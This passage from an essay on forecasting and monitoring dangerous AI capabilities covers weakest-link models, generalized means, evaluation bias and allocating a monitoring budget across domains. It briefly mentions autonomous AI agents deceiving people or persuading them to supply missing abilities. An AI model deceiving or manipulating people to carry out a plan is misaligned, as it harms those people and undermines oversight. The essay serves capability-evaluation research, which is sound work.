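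However, only part of AI research can be scored automatically. Kirgis and colleagues list 15 selected evaluations and demonstrations of AI doing AI research. Twelve use tasks with a narrow metric or fixed grading criteria, and only three involve human review of open-ended research. So even someone who accepts that AI research is the greatest danger has a reason to pay for expert judges. Epoch AI adds that the most consequential research happens inside companies, where outsiders can't easily observe it, and that realistic tests need a lot of expensive computing power.

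### The weakest of several abilities

Both views treat each domain as a separate source of harm. But a harmful project may require abilities from several domains at once, in which case it becomes possible only when the last of those abilities develops.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 because of a weak link, a faulty seal, although most of its other parts worked. Economists have applied the idea of weak links to growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that weak links limit the growth AI can bring. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and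 colleagues, 2025) compares an artificial mind to an engine that is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components". None of these works is about harm, but an attack can also consist of many steps that all have to succeed.

Suppose a harmful project needs coding at level 9 and judgment at level 9, and a model has 9 and 4. An average of the two reports 6.5, which looks like most of the way to 9. But the project is blocked, and it stays blocked if coding rises to 12 and the average to 8. If each ability grows at a steady rate, the waiting time is

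T = max over abilities of (required level − current level) / growth per year

If judgment improves by one level a year, the project becomes possible after (9 − 4) / 1 = 5 years. Faster progress in coding would not shorten this wait, but if judgment improves by 1.5 levels a year, it falls to 3.3 years.

An average can also be falsely reassuring. If a model scores 9 in both coding and judgment but 0 in a third ability that the project doesn't need, its average is only 6, even though its weakness wouldn't stop it from carrying out the project.

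There are intermediate cases between an average and a minimum. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the generalized mean of n scores,

M = ((a₁^p + … + aₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how much a strength can make up for a weakness. For levels 9 and 4, p = 1 gives the ordinary average of 6.5, p close to 0 gives 6, and p = −1 gives about 5.5. As p decreases further, the result approaches the minimum, 4.

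GPT-5 scores 58% on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* with the ordinary average (p = 1) but 16% with p = 0. The 16% is partly arbitrary because it depends on the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for zeros. Without that substitution, GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories would make the whole result zero. A substitute 10,000 times larger would multiply the result by 10,000^(1/10), or about 2.5, and raise it to 40%. Fourati rejects the pure minimum as impractical because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. A monitor can avoid both problems by reporting each ability separately, next to the level that a particular harm requires.

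It isn't clear whether AI research behaves more like an average of its inputs or a minimum. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers' work. This elasticity of substitution equals 1 / (1 − p), where p is the exponent. One version of the analysis gives 2.58, or p ≈ 0.6, which is fairly close to an average. Another, which measures computing power in frontier-scale experiments, gives −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18, indistinguishable from the value of zero for a strict minimum. These estimates rely on simplifying assumptions and limited data, according to the paper, and they concern substitution between computing power and labour rather than between coding and judgment.

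If harm requires a minimum level of ability, a monitor needs to know whether a model has reached that level, not just which model is best. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, cites an experiment in which researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their ranking hardly changed. A benchmark like this is a guide to progress but doesn't establish how capable a model is. Suppose judgment improves by one point a year. If a cheap test gives a score of 9 when the true level is 4, the monitor will expect the harm five years too early.

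Cheap tests, such as the written biology tests, are more useful for ruling out a harm than for confirming it. If a model clearly lacks one ability that a project requires, the project is blocked however well the model does at the rest. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that some of its tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold but can't establish that it has.

### When people supply the missing ability

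The main objection to the weakest-link argument is that people can supply what a model lacks. A criminal with judgment at level 9 and coding at level 2 could use the model that has coding at 9 and judgment at 4, and the two together would have everything the project needs. The model's weak judgment wouldn't matter, because the criminal would need only its coding.

For deliberate misuse, the most important ability is the one that would-be attackers lack and AI can provide. That ability may well be easy to score. For example, criminals who already know whom to rob and how to launder money may lack only the skill to break into the network.

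This assumes that the person and the model each contribute their best, which often didn't happen when novices answered biology questions with a model's help. If every attack requires a skilled human partner, the supply of such people also limits the number of attacks. An AI system that could do the whole job would remove this limit.

An AI system's weakest ability matters more when the system acts on its own, unless it can get people to help. Luna, the agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, already manages two employees. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, includes deceiving people when the plan requires it. A persuasive system could make up for some of its other weaknesses, which strengthens the case for measuring persuasion.

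Attackers can also choose projects that avoid AI's weaknesses. A scam may need persuasion but no laboratory work or original research. A weak ability delays only the projects that need it, so the first serious harm could occur before AI has the abilities that more ambitious projects require.

### Dividing a monitor's budget

Survey statisticians face a similar problem when some groups of people cost more to interview than others. Their standard rule can help a monitor decide how many observations to buy in each domain:

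n ∝ W × S / √c

Here n is the number of observations in a domain, and W is the domain's importance. S is the spread (standard deviation) of results across observations, and c is the cost of one observation.

The rule minimises the error in an importance-weighted sum. Each domain contributes W² × S² / n to the variance of that sum. One more observation costs c and reduces the variance by about W² × S² / n². The split is best when an extra dollar reduces the variance by the same amount in every domain. W² × S² / (n² × c) must then be equal across domains, so n must be proportional to W × S / √c, as the rule states.

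Suppose two domains have equal importance and spread, and observations cost $10 in one and $1,000 in the other. The square roots of the costs differ by a factor of 10, so the monitor should buy ten cheap observations for every costly one. A budget of $110,000 pays for 1,000 cheap observations and 100 costly ones. The costly observations make up 9% of the total but use 91% of the budget.

A monitor who spends 90% of the same budget on the cheap domain gets 9,900 cheap observations and 11 costly ones. If both success rates are near 50%, the standard error of their average is 7.5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 under the rule. The thousands of extra cheap observations barely reduce that error, because nearly all of it comes from the costly domain.

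The conclusion holds even if people disagree considerably about how important each domain is. At these prices and with equal spread, the costly domain should get more than half the money unless it is less than a tenth as important as the cheap one. Someone who thinks hacking is five times as dangerous as persuasion could still spend most of the budget on persuasion experiments if their costs differed this much.

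Importance is hard to estimate, so disagreements about it could be larger than tenfold. Yu and colleagues recommend basing it on severity and likelihood. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way. They also calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in risk once the calculation includes how often dangerous situations arise in real use.

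The rule also assumes that each observation has a fixed price and that the monitor can buy any number of them. This is roughly true of online persuasion experiments but not of laboratory trials. The 2025 trial of novices cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and much of that would have been spent on organizing the trial whatever its size. A monitor with $110,000 couldn't run a version large enough to give a clear answer. Several organizations could share the cost of one trial, or a monitor could save for one every few years.

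Another assumption is that the measurements are unbiased. If tests accept patches that maintainers would reject, running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The monitor should pay for enough human reviews to estimate that bias, and repeat them as models change. The rule also treats domains as unrelated. Nobody has established that cheap scores predict costly ones well for persuasion or laboratory work, but if they did, the monitor could use them to adjust its estimates and buy fewer costly observations.

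Finally, the rule is designed for a sum, and it can waste money if harm depends on the weakest ability. In the earlier example, coding has already reached the level the project needs, so further coding tests can't change the forecast and the money should go to measuring judgment. But if a $10 test showed the model's coding was only at level 3, the project would be blocked however good the model's judgment was. The monitor could then put off the $1,000 observations until coding came closer to the required level, unless a person was likely to supply the code.
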